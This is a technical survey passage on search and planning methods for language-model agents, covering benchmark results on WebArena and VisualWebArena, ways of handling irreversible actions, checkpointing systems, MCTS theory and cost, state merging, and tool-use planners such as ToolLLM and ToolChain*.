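All of these agents could take at most five actions. Giving GPT-4o up to 30 actions without search raised its VisualWebArena score only to 19.8%, so longer attempts could not replace search. Llama-3 improved so much partly because GPT-4o served as its evaluator. With the weaker open model LLaVA as evaluator, Llama-3 reached 13.5% on VisualWebArena. Koh and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller on WebArena because their evaluator relies mainly on screenshots.

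They ran their other experiments on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, which were somewhat easier than the full set.

| Method, with GPT-4o | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| Search, c = 5 | 32.0% |
| Search, c = 20 | 37.0% |
| Search, c = 20, true reward as evaluator | 43.5% |
| Best of about seven complete runs, chosen by the evaluator | 30% |

The last row is a form of parallel sampling, with the same evaluator choosing among the runs. Five runs use about as much computation as the tree with c = 5, and the difference there was small. Repeated runs levelled off at 30% at around seven runs, only about four tasks below the tree's 32.0%. The case for the tree is that it kept improving with a larger budget, up to c = 20.

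Looking far ahead contributed less than comparing alternatives. A search that tried five actions but looked only one step ahead solved 32.0% of the tasks, achieving 60% of the total gain. Looking two steps ahead raised the success rate to 35.0%, and looking five steps ahead raised it to 37.0%. Averaging the evaluator's readings mattered about as much as the tree's size. With one reading per node instead of 20, the full search solved 28.5%.

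The true reward comes from the benchmark and shows whether a state completes the task, with no credit for partial progress. The search can therefore use it to decide when to stop, but not which states to explore next. So 43.5% is roughly the share of tasks for which the search reached a solution. A better evaluator could have recovered some of the 6.5 points between that figure and 37.0%, but for most of the failed tasks, the visited nodes included no solution.

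VisualWebArena also labels tasks by the number of actions a person would need. Search raised the success rate from 34.2% to 42.3% on tasks of up to three actions. On tasks of four to nine actions, the rate rose from 12.7% to 22.2%, the largest improvement, and on tasks of ten or more it rose from 10.2% to 14.9%. The limit of five actions probably reduced the gain on the longest tasks, and Koh and colleagues expect that longer tasks need deeper trees.

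They also acknowledge that their search is slow. With c = 20, the agent may need up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search.

### The gain in proportion

Koh and colleagues found that search raised a weak agent's success rate on WebArena by 4.2 percentage points. Their paper also lists AgentOccam-Judge, which does not use this search, at 45.7%, more than twice the search agent's score. AgentOccam changes how the model receives the page, and some other listed agents follow instructions written for particular websites. Koh and colleagues point out that such techniques could be combined with search.

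He and colleagues tried this with SteP, an agent that follows small prewritten routines for common web tasks. Their tree search solved 35.8% of WebArena tasks without SteP and 39.8% when SteP chose the actions. SteP alone had solved about 33%, although with a different model. Without the tree, but with its memory of visited pages, He and colleagues' own agent solved 23.9%. The rise from 23.9% to 35.8% suggests that a well-built tree can add more than Koh and colleagues found, but He and colleagues' agent was still well behind AgentOccam-Judge.

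Scores have risen a lot since then. Steel.dev's *WebArena* leaderboard, which collects published results, had WebTactix in first place in May 2026 and still did in July. WebTactix uses DeepSeek v3.2 and solved 74.3% of the tasks, close to the human rate of 78.2%. In May, Koh and colleagues' 19.2% was in 27th place, and two newer tree-search agents, Plan-MCTS with GPT-5-mini (55.3%) and WebOperator with GPT-4o (54.6%), were 11th and 12th. Many entries use older models, so the list probably understates what the best models of late 2026 could do.

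The benchmark itself contains errors. *Surfer 2* reports correcting the labels of 71 tasks, nearly 9% of the total. *WebArena Verified* describes an audit of all 812 tasks, which repaired faulty scoring and clarified ambiguous instructions. A difference of a few points between agents may therefore reflect how the tasks were scored.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Resetting works only if someone controls the whole environment. An agent on a real shopping site can't restore the site's database to try another branch. Placing an order, submitting a form, deleting a record or sending a message can have effects that no browser action will reverse. The problem is worse with parallel sampling, because each run has to finish before the evaluator can compare it with the others.

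The simplest response is to block such actions. Koh and colleagues suggest either a classifier that recognizes them and stops the search from expanding those nodes, or fixed rules that put certain pages off limits. They tested neither. Blocking is suitable while the agent compares products, but if the user has asked for a purchase, the agent must eventually be allowed to make it.

Dihan and colleagues' WebOperator postpones these actions instead. It checks what the agent is about to press and treats most buttons and the Enter key as risky, but not links or buttons with labels such as "back" or "search". It usually tries safe actions first. After a risky action, it checks what the browser sent to the server. A GET request normally only retrieves information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. If the action did change something, WebOperator discards all earlier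 nodes and makes the current state the root of a new tree.

The first check is deliberately cautious, and only about 37% of the actions it flagged were irreversible. The second check is more accurate but comes too late to prevent a mistake, so it can only keep the search from returning to states that no longer exist.

Dihan and colleagues added their agent's features one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks, using GPT-4o.

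| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One action at a time | 47.7% |
| With checks for invalid actions, and several varied proposals per step | 54.8% |
| With basic tree search | 51.6% |
| With handling of irreversible actions, and saved addresses for backtracking | 51.6% |
| With rules that favor safe actions and postpone risky ones | 58.7% |
| With rehearsal in a second tab | 60.0% |

Basic tree search made the agent worse. The tree helped only after the later additions, and the complete version solved just eight more tasks than the best version without a tree. Much of the agent's lead over Koh and colleagues' search therefore comes from something other than the tree. Even so, the agent backtracked at least once in about 40% of its successes on the full benchmark.

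### Simulating the outcome

An agent can also avoid unwanted effects by predicting what an action would do. RAP did this for blocks on a table, and WebDreamer does it for websites (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*). At each step, the agent proposes several actions and removes the irrelevant ones. A language model then describes in a few sentences how each remaining action would change the page. If the task is to find a disk drive in a shop, for example, it might predict that clicking "Electronics" will show a list of subcategories. An evaluator scores the predicted outcomes on the same scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the agent carries out only the best action. It then repeats the process from the real page that results.

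Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with Koh and colleagues' search on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. GPT-4o served as the model for all three agents.

| Method | Tasks solved | Time per task, classified ads | Time per task, forum | Time per task, shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 17.6% | 68 s | 84 s | 88 s |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 184 s | 234 s | 179 s |
| Tree search | 26.2% | 749 s | 972 s | 786 s |

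WebDreamer achieved about 70% of tree search's improvement and was more than four times as fast. Tree search solved six more tasks than WebDreamer, a difference that could be due to chance. WebDreamer took about as many real actions as the agent without search, while tree search took two to three times as many.

WebDreamer also works on real websites, where tree search cannot be used. It raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on the 104 tasks in Mind2Web-Live. Gu and colleagues had no tree-search results for either benchmark because they could not reset the sites.

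The predictions contributed to the gain. When Gu and colleagues skipped them and had the evaluator score the proposed actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than it did without planning. Looking two or three steps ahead gave worse results than looking one step ahead, though still better than not planning. The model tended to imagine convenient next actions that the predicted page would not have offered, so every path began to look promising.

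GPT-4o is expensive to use for these predictions, so Gu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, on 3.1 million examples of what happened to a web page after an action. Using its predictions, the agent solved 35% of Online-Mind2Web tasks and 24% of Mind2Web-Live tasks, close to the results with GPT-4o. The same small model without this training reached 31% and 19.2%. Further training on VisualWebArena's own sites improved results on the classified ads and shopping sites but not on the forum, whose pages are full of text.

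Simulation reduces the number of real actions but does not make them reversible. For example, WebDreamer could place a real order by clicking a button that it wrongly predicted would open a summary page.

### Checkpoints and forks

When the agent works on a computer that its operator controls, the operator can save the machine's state as a checkpoint and restore it later. Forking starts a second copy of the machine from the checkpoint, so that two branches can run side by side. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine, and the checkpoint needs to cover only that sandbox.

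To return to an earlier step, a search must restore memory as well as files. A running program may hold a file's contents in memory, and the two no longer match if only the file is restored. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, therefore save files and memory together. They observed that about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the file data change between two steps of a typical search for a software fix, so their system saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of edits and places an empty layer on top, so the search can go back by switching layers. For memory, it keeps a paused copy of the running program and clones it when the search returns to that point.

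Researchers measured how long several systems took per checkpoint and per restore in recorded MCTS runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. E2B and CubeSandbox are existing systems that save and restore whole virtual machines.

| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Restart and repeat earlier actions | – | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.86 ms |

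If DeltaBox has discarded the paused copy to free memory, restoring takes 9.3 ms. Each search had 30 iterations and needed about 28 restores. Saving and restoring took 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, but only 1–2% with DeltaBox. DeltaBox does most of the saving while the agent waits for the language model.

How much this matters depends on how long the system waits for the model. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on nine system-administration tasks. Its system took checkpoints ten times as fast as one that saved everything each time, but the slower system needed only 9% more time overall. Each node required two model calls, and most of the saving could be done while they ran. Faster models would leave less time for this. Both teams replayed recorded searches, so their results show how much time checkpoints save, but not whether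 they help agents solve more tasks.

Guo and colleagues tested how rollback affects performance in three video games by letting the agent return to an earlier point after losing. With rollback, it scored 15 times as high in Mario and 1.4 times as high in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of the improvement came from taking the checkpoints, which raised scores even when the agent never used them, perhaps by changing the games' timing. After a rollback, the agent keeps its memory of the failed attempt, much as LATS keeps its reflections.

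Branching is faster still when it covers only files. BranchFS gives each branch its own view of a folder and copies a file only when the branch changes it (Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Fork, Explore, Commit*). It creates a branch in less than 350 microseconds, regardless of the folder's size. When one branch succeeds, BranchFS applies its changes to the original folder and invalidates the other branches. Wang and Zheng also propose a new Linux system call to separate running programs in the same way, but their measurements cover only files.

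None of these local checkpoints can restore a database on someone else's server. Guo and colleagues' Planarian can undo an agent's changes to such a database by saving the old rows before each command alters a table, then reversing the changes starting with the latest. In 50 database tasks, this and the local checkpoints together added 3% to the running time. The prototype supports only SQL databases and relies on nobody else changing the same data. It also can't keep two versions of the database open for parallel branches unless the database offers that feature. Planarian still has to block any request it cannot undo.

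Restoring a checkpoint can make an irreversible action more dangerous. Suppose an agent pays a supplier, and the program then restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent may write the request again with a new request number, which the bank would treat as a second payment. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes logging every irreversible call outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the time or request number differ, the agent receives the old response and no second payment takes place. If the amount or recipient has changed, the system blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier one and requires it to start an explicitly separate branch.

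## Why does the cost grow so fast with the length of a task?

Fast checkpoints make it cheap to return to a node, but they don't reduce the number of nodes. That number depends on the branching factor b and the depth d of the tree. Each node has b children, so the first level holds b nodes, the second b², and so on. The total below the root is

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

A tree with five branches at each node has 3,905 nodes below the root if it is five levels deep. If it is 20 levels deep, the last level alone has 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, nodes. At one node per second, searching the five-level tree would take 65 minutes, and searching the last level of the 20-level tree would take about three million years.

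Adding depth enlarges a search tree more than adding breadth does. Doubling the branching factor of the five-level tree from five to ten raises the number of end points from 3,125 to 100,000, while doubling the depth instead raises it to about 9.8 million. Splitting a long task into stages can therefore greatly reduce the amount of search. Four separate five-level trees with a branching factor of five have only 15,620 nodes in total.

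No agent searches such a tree in full. On a 20-step task, LATS with 50 trajectories and five candidates per step adds at most 5,000 nodes. This limits the computation, but the search covers a smaller share of the tree with every extra step. How much that lowers the chance of finding a solution depends on the evaluator. The search would need only 100 nodes, five at each of the 20 steps, if the evaluator always ranked the right action first, but it might have to go through most of the 9.5 × 10^13 end points if the scores carried no information.

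Keeping only a few proposals per node risks leaving out the action the task needs. Suppose the agent's proposals include that action 95% of the time. The chance that they include it at every step is 36% over 20 steps (0.95^20) and about 8% over 50. For a 90% chance over 50 steps, they would have to include it 99.8% of the time. This calculation assumes that each step has one right action and that misses are independent. The real odds are often better, because many tasks have several routes to the goal or let the agent recover from a detour.

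### What the theory guarantees

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much simulation a program needs to plan when there are too many states to list. In a Markov decision process, each action earns a reward and leads to a next state, possibly by chance. The program uses a simulator that returns one sample result for any state and action. It tries each of k actions C times from the current state, does the same from every state it reaches, and continues to depth H. It then works back up the tree, averaging the C results for each action and taking the best average as the state's value. The running time is O((kC)^H).

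This bound grows exponentially with the horizon, H, but does not depend on the number of states. A store with a billion pages is no harder in this respect than one with a thousand, because a sample of outcomes is enough to estimate an average. H is finite only because the method discounts future rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is less than 1, so rewards beyond a certain depth hardly affect the choice.

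The guarantee requires far too much computation to use directly. With five actions, a discount of γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 per step, and a required accuracy of 0.1 on a scale that runs up to 10, the formulas give a depth of 101 and about nine trillion samples of every action at every node. Agent tasks need an even longer horizon, because a correct purchase at step 50 is usually worth about as much as one at step 5, which puts γ close to 1.

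Kearns and colleagues found that sampling less at deeper levels reduces the running time to its square root, which is still exponential. They also proved that no method can avoid exponential growth in general. Their proof uses a tree with two actions per node and a single reward in a randomly chosen leaf. A program that has only the simulator must make on the order of 2^H calls to find the reward, because the earlier nodes contain no information about where it is. This limit applies fully when the only signal comes at the end, but it does not rule out efficient search on a particular task where a useful evaluator provides information earlier.

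Kocsis and Szepesvári designed UCT to waste fewer samples. They reasoned that ignoring half of the actions at every level would reduce a program's work by a factor of 2^D, where D is the depth. They proved that the error in UCT's value estimate shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, where n is the number of trials, and that the chance of choosing the wrong first action falls to zero. In tests on random two-player games, UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) trials, where B is the branching factor, which is similar to alpha-beta, the standard pruning method for such games. Halving the exponent would reduce 5^20 to about 9.8 million, although a result from two-player games may not carry over to an agent without an opponent.

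Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out a gap in the theorem's proof, which treats the results at a node as more independent than they are. What the program finds below a node depends on which branches it chose there earlier, and those choices depend on still earlier results. They proved convergence for a different exploration bonus, which grows with t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) for a parent with t visits and a child with s. After 10,000 visits to the parent and 100 to the child, this bonus is 1.0, while the logarithmic one is 0.30 (with both weights set to 1). The program therefore returns to neglected branches more often. AlphaGo Zero's bonus, t^(1/2)/s, has a similar form. According to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), later work extended the result from deterministic environments to ones where actions have random outcomes.

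The repair changes little for agents in practice, because a theorem about search as the number of trials grows without limit implies almost nothing about a search that stops after 50.

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives an example that shows how long the wait can be. At each of D steps, the program can stop or continue. With D = 10, stopping immediately earns 0.9, stopping after one step earns 0.8, and so on down to 0 after nine steps. Continuing all the way earns 1. Until the program first reaches the end, continuing always earns less than stopping would have. The averages therefore favor stopping at every level, and only the exploration bonus can push the search further.

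A software agent could face the same problem. Suppose a quick patch makes nine out of ten tests pass, while the proper fix replaces a whole module. Each edit of the replacement breaks another test, until the last edit makes all ten pass. An evaluator that counts passing tests would keep steering the search back to the patch. An evaluator that scored a half-finished replacement as progress would avoid this.

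*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects the original proof and calculates how fast the number of trials grows. Under UCT, the number of visits to one level must grow exponentially with the number of visits to the level below. These requirements compound across levels, so the number of trials before the first full reward is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with D. A variant with a larger bonus, and AlphaGo's rule when its network rates both moves equally, do better but still need a double exponential number of trials, roughly 2^(2^D). At depth 30, the formula for the larger bonus gives at least 2^256 trials, or about 10^77, while trying every path in a binary tree of that depth would take about a billion.

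The result does not apply when the environment has no randomness and the program never revisits a finished branch. Orseau and Munos note that it applies again if the tree has no end points, because the program then has to keep visiting the same nodes. Language agents are somewhat closer to that case, because they can nearly always try another action. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a safer rule, with much larger bonuses near the root. Its worst case is only exponential in the depth, but it divides its early trials almost evenly between branches even when one is clearly better.

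### What each node costs an agent

In a Go program, every node costs about the same small amount. An agent pays separately for proposing actions, scoring the results, running tools and returning to earlier states. The total is approximately

C = N · (p + m·e + t) + R · s

where N is the number of nodes, p is the cost of proposing one action, e is the cost of one reading by the evaluator, m is the number of readings per node, t is the cost of running the action, R is the number of restores, and s is the cost of each. A search that postpones evaluation or discards duplicate proposals, as Koh and colleagues' does, needs a separate count for each item.

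A small search on a 50-step task might try five actions at every step, score each one once, and keep only the best. That takes 250 proposals, 250 evaluations, 250 tool runs and up to 250 restores. An agent without search makes 50 proposals and 50 tool runs, so the search makes ten times as many model calls (500 instead of 50). Because the search keeps only one node per step, N grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially.

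But p, e and s also rise as the task goes on. If a restore means resetting the environment and replaying every earlier action, five restores per step add 6,125 actions to the 250 that explore something new. Checkpoints avoid this. The cost of the model calls rises because the agent reads its whole history before each action. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens per step, the first call reads 1,000 tokens and the fiftieth reads 50,000. A single run without search then reads

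1,000 · (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 input tokens

Twice as many steps would take about four times as many tokens, 5.05 million, so even without exponential branching, the number of tokens grows with the square of the task's length. The cautious search above, with five proposals and five evaluations per step, reads about 13 million tokens over 50 steps if each proposal and evaluation is a separate call.

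Prompt caching reduces this part of the bill. The model's provider stores the results of processing a prompt, and if the next prompt starts with the same text, the model processes only what follows. Of the 1,275,000 tokens in the single run, only 50,000 are new, and the other 1,225,000 are repeated. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the run costs as much as 172,500 ordinary input tokens, a saving of 86%. The saving depends on the provider's discount and on any charge for storing the text. Even with caching, the cost of the repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of steps.

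Tree search suits caching because all the children of a node share the same history. But if the program takes a long time to return to a branch, the stored results may have expired. And if it inserts a reflection on a failed attempt near the start of the prompt, the model must process everything after that point again. Caching also doesn't reduce the number of output tokens or tool runs, or raise the limit on how much text the model can read.

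The cost of long histories has already kept researchers from running some comparisons. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) left Reflexion out of one set of tests because giving GPT-4 the record of a 128-step attempt was too expensive.

### When different paths lead to the same state

Many nodes in a tree may be duplicates. Suppose an agent has to fill in ten fields of a form, in any order. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, but the contents of the form depend only on which of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of fields the agent has filled in. A tree of all partial and complete orders has 9,864,101 nodes, counting the root, while a graph that merges identical forms has only 1,024.

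Merging states saves work only when different orders of the same actions lead to the same state. If choosing a country changes the list of regions, some orders lead to different forms or are impossible. If every order leads to a different state, the program has nothing to merge, and comparing states is wasted work.

Merging identical states can remove the exponential growth. Kearns and colleagues point out that if the program can reach only N₀ different states, merging identical ones at each level keeps the tree at most N₀ states wide. Its size is then proportional to N₀ · H, where H is the horizon, so it grows linearly with the horizon. Leurent and Maillard, in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2020), proved a similar result for their own planning algorithm. Its performance guarantee is better than the one for a tree when trajectories overlap, and the same when they don't. Czech, Korus and Kersting,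 in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), turned AlphaZero's search tree into a graph so that branches could share information and the search used less memory.

LATS stores the whole history in each node, so it can't merge different routes to the same state. If one route fills in the name and then the address, and another does the reverse, they end in separate nodes even when the resulting forms are identical.

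Wei and colleagues explain that keeping the full reasoning history in a node lets the evaluator judge a step in context, while a node with only a single state and action is simpler to score but provides less context. The history also records what an agent has learned. Two agents may have identical shopping carts, but if only one has read that a nightstand arrives without its drawers, their best next actions may differ. To merge two nodes safely, a search has to compare both the environment and the relevant facts the agent knows.

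One way to decide which nodes to merge is to compare their beliefs. In planning problems where the program can't see the full state, a belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states. BROPOP, a 2025 method by Theeuwes, Venturato and Rens, merges nodes with similar beliefs, which it finds using a form of hashing that tends to put similar items in the same group. A language agent rarely has explicit probabilities, so its designer would first have to turn pages of text into a compact record of what the agent knows.

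Nodes can also be merged by meaning. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) observes that trees of written reasoning contain many rarely visited nodes that have much the same meaning but different wording. Some methods convert each node's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then cluster and merge nodes whose numbers are close. This risks merging nodes whose small difference in wording is decisive, such as "nickel finish" and "nickel-coloured finish".

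The paper's own method keeps the nodes separate and changes the visit count in the exploration bonus. A small network uses the language model's internal activity to estimate how familiar a state is, given the states already visited, so a reworded version of a familiar idea no longer gets the full bonus for being new. This addresses a weakness that Kocsis and Szepesvári identified in 2006. When a search rarely reaches the same state twice, its stored averages are of little use, and it does no better than choosing actions at random.

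### Updating a node with several parents

Merging also complicates backpropagation, because the program has to decide which of a node's parents should learn about a new result.

Suppose node C has two parents, A and B. The search has reached C four times through A, with one success, and six times through B, with five successes. C's overall average is 6/10 = 0.6. If the program updates only the path it took each time, A's average for C is only 1/4 = 0.25, and the search may explore A too little, even though the results through B are evidence that C is good.

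If the program instead sends every result to both parents, it credits A with six trials that never passed through A, which raises A's visit count and shrinks its exploration bonus. If A and B are both children of the root, the root may also count each trial twice. UCT's formula then mixes how much information the program has about a node with how often it has chosen that node from a particular parent, two quantities that are the same in a tree.

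A common solution is to store C's average at C and a separate visit count on each link. From A, the program would then use the value 0.6 but calculate the bonus from the four visits that came through A. *UCD*, by Saffidine, Cazenave and Méhat, presents a framework with separate settings for calculating the child's average, the parent's number of trials and the child's number of trials, and tests different combinations on several games.

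Web agents face a further problem because a graph of pages usually contains loops. If an agent opens a product and goes back, merging the two visits to the results page makes that page its own ancestor, and a simple update could loop forever. Merging only nodes at the same depth, as Kearns and colleagues do, prevents this, but the program must then keep a separate copy of the page for every depth at which it appears.

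### Keeping an archive of states

Intelligent Go-Explore builds on Go-Explore and doesn't use a tree of values. Go-Explore achieved superhuman scores in difficult Atari games by saving the states it discovered, returning to promising ones and exploring from there with random actions. It used hand-written rules to choose which state to return to and which new states to keep. For example, it might treat two screens as the same state if they looked alike at low resolution.

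Lu and colleagues used GPT-4 to make these decisions. The program gives the model a numbered list of saved states, and the model picks the most promising one. The program restores that state and lists the actions already tried from it, and the model chooses a short series of actions. Finally, the model decides which resulting states are new and interesting enough to save. The archive holds real states copied from the environment, so the search can't restart from a state the model wrongly imagined. Rejecting uninteresting states also partly replaces merging, because near-duplicates can be left out of the archive.

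They tested the method on the Game of 24 and on two sets of simulated worlds. In BabyAI, the agent moves objects around a grid that it can only partly see. In TextWorld, it explores rooms and handles objects by typing commands. The Game of 24 takes three actions. The BabyAI tasks allow 64 or 128, and the TextWorld games allow 25, 40 or 80. The table covers BabyAI's "put next to" task and TextWorld's cooking game.

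| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| No filtering of the archive | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random choice of action | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| No list of actions already tried | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Original Go-Explore rules | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing where to return hardly mattered in the three-step game, but it made a difference of 36 percentage points in BabyAI. The list of tried actions mattered more in the short game than in BabyAI, because a longer task has many more states and the search returns to each one less often. Without filtering, the BabyAI archive grew to about eight times its normal size. The two simulated worlds had only 25 runs per version, with margins of error of up to 20 points, so only the larger differences are reliable.

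Exhaustive search can still compete with language-model agents when the tree is small. Lu and colleagues count at most 1,152 paths in a Game of 24 puzzle, and depth-first search eventually overtook all three of their simpler language-model agents. Intelligent Go-Explore solved every puzzle within 150 operations and was 70.8% faster than depth-first search on average. In TextWorld's Coin Collector, a maze game, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method that found the coin. It behaved much like breadth-first search, choosing rooms with unexplored exits and discarding rooms that had none left.

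The comparisons gave every method the same number of environment steps, but Intelligent Go-Explore made extra model calls to choose states and filter the archive. It also compared each new state with the entire archive, so each decision takes more computation as the archive grows. Lu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the most similar saved states instead. Like the tree searches on test websites, Intelligent Go-Explore needs an environment that can return to a saved state.

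### Reporting the cost

Counting environment steps, nodes or tokens can make the same method look cheap or expensive. Wei and colleagues therefore propose a Standardized Compute-Reporting Protocol, which asks researchers to report four quantities: the computation used by the model that proposes actions, the computation used by the evaluator, the cost of verification (such as running tests), and the total time. For the computation on one task, they suggest the approximation

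C_total ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify

P is the number of parameters in a model, and T is the number of tokens it processes. The factor of two is there because a model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

Suppose a model with eight billion parameters processes 100,000 tokens to propose actions, and an evaluator with 70 billion parameters processes 20,000. The proposals take 1.6 × 10^15 operations and the evaluations 2.8 × 10^15. The evaluator processes one-sixth of the tokens but accounts for nearly two-thirds of the computation, so counting only tokens would understate its share.

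Wei and colleagues recommend reporting results at several budgets as well as the usual accuracy. These results could be the success rate for a given number of operations or the number of tokens used per solved task. The protocol does not rank methods or limit how much computation they may use.

The formula leaves some gaps for agents. Companies rarely publish the parameter counts of closed models, so outsiders can't calculate the first two terms and have to use prices instead. The formula also counts a token from a cached history the same as a new one, unless the researcher separates them. It has no term for restores or for tools that do anything other than verify answers. The total time includes their delays, but their price isn't counted anywhere, so a paper on a web or software agent would have to list it separately.

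## What happens as the tool library grows?

A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to load a file or look up an order. An agent that has 61 tools and makes 20 calls can choose among 61^20, or about 5 × 10^35, sequences of tool names. Each call also needs arguments, such as which file to load, so the number of possible call sequences is far larger.

The model proposes only a few actions at each node, not one for each of the 61 tools, so the branching factor can stay at five as the library grows. But a larger library makes it less likely that the five proposals include the right tool. If the chance of including it falls from 95% to 90% at each step, the chance of including it at all 20 steps falls from 36% to 12%.

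Tool descriptions also take up space in the prompt. In *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, Anthropic (2025) gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools from five services fill about 55,000 tokens. With those tools, a search that makes 250 proposals, as in the 50-step example above, would process nearly 14 million tokens of descriptions, more than its 13 million tokens of history. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text, but the model still has to tell similar tools apart. Anthropic found that the most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments. In its documentation for *tool search*, Anthropic warns that models choose less accurately once the prompt contains more than 30 to 50 tools.

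### Early searches: ToolLLM and ToolChain*

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 16,464 APIs, interfaces that let programs use outside services such as weather forecasts. They needed examples of successful API use to train a small model, but ReAct, which never returns to an earlier step, failed too often to produce them. So they had ChatGPT search depth-first. At each node, the model either calls an API or calls a function that abandons the branch. When the program tries another branch, it shows the model the alternatives already explored and asks for a different one. Qin and colleagues chose this over breadth-first search because they needed only one valid path per request, and exploring every branch at each level would have taken too many model calls.

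They also ran ReAct repeatedly until it had cost as much as the search, and counted a request as passed if any run succeeded.

| Type of request | ReAct | ReAct repeated at equal cost | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 37.8% | 49.4% | 58.0% |
| Several tools from one category | 40.6% | 49.4% | 70.6% |
| Several tools from one collection | 27.6% | 34.6% | 62.8% |
| Average | 35.3% | 44.5% | 63.8% |

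This is good evidence that search works better than repetition, especially on requests that need several tools. ChatGPT also judged which runs had passed, but its verdicts agreed with human annotators' 87.1% of the time. Search helped the stronger model less in the main experiments, raising ChatGPT's pass rate from 40.2% to 64.8% and GPT-4's from 57.2% to 71.1%.

In these tests, the agent received only the APIs that Qin and colleagues had used to write the request, at most 15 for requests involving several tools, so the search did not have to choose among all 16,464. In a further test, a separate program picked the five APIs whose descriptions best matched the request. The small model they had trained passed 67.3% of requests with these five and 66.7% with the original set, partly because many APIs in the library can replace one another.

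Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ToolChain**, used A* search instead. Their program expands the unfinished plan with the lowest f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where both costs combine evidence from earlier successes with the model's own predictions:

g(n) = Σ (1 − m(i))^α · (1 − c(i))^(1−α), summed over every step i up to n

h(n) = (1 − p(n))^β · (1 − q(n))^(1−β)

Here m measures how similar the plan so far is to the closest successful plan in memory. It is the length of the longest series of actions that both contain in the same order, divided by the length of the shorter plan. The term c is the share of ten sampled proposals that match this action. For the remaining cost, p is the action's usual position in past plans, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The model also drafts the plan through to the end, and q is the fraction of that draft already complete. Both weights, α and β, are 0.5.

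If three of a plan's four actions match a saved plan, and six of ten samples proposed the latest action, that step costs √(0.25 · 0.4) ≈ 0.32. If that action usually comes halfway through a plan, and the model imagines eight steps in all, with four still to come, then the estimated remaining cost, h, is √(0.5 · 0.5) = 0.5.

With these costs, A* is not guaranteed to find the lowest-cost plan. A step that all ten samples propose has zero cost, so h can overestimate the remaining cost. In long plans, h also has little influence, because it never exceeds 1 while the accumulated cost g keeps growing. The search then tends to favor short, unfinished plans.

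Zhuang and colleagues tested four sets of tasks from a benchmark called ToolBench, which is unrelated to the ToolLLM dataset of the same name. The table gives success rates with GPT-3.5.

| Tasks | Functions available | ReAct | MCTS | ToolChain* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home search | 15 | 83.0% | 85.0% | 93.0% |
| Trip booking | 20 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Household activities | 40 | 20.5% | 24.4% | 28.6% |
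| Google Sheets | 108 | 47.1% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Average | – | 59.3% | 64.8% | 68.5% |

With GPT-4, the averages were 69.6%, 72.1% and 74.7%. Both searches gained most over ReAct in the largest library, where they differed by one task out of 70. ToolChain* ran 37.2% faster than Tree of Thoughts with breadth-first search and about five times as fast as MCTS (415.84% faster). The MCTS baseline continues each new branch to an end point, calling the model at every step, while ToolChain* adds only the next action.

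Removing g lowered the average success rate from 68.5% to 40.3%, because the search then favoured whichever plan looked closest to finished. Removing h lowered it to 62.3%. The model's own predictions helped more than the memory of past plans. For example, removing c lowered the success rate by 6.8 points, compared with 3.0 points for m.

*ToolTree* (Yang et al., 2026) returns to MCTS, using a language model to evaluate tool choices in two stages and prune weak branches. It reports an average gain of about 10% over the best earlier planners on four benchmarks.

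### A benchmark with longer plans

Most tests of tool use need only a few calls. *ML-Tool-Bench*, by Chittepu and colleagues (December 2025, revised November 2026), needs 20 or more. It has 15 challenges from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, and 61 tools. In one challenge, the agent predicts which passengers vanished from a fictional spaceship. It has to load the data, fill in missing values, convert categories to numbers, train a model and save its predictions in the right format. Each method gets ten trials per challenge. The benchmark measures how often a method produces a valid result and where its predictions would rank on the competition's leaderboard, with 100 as the top percentile.

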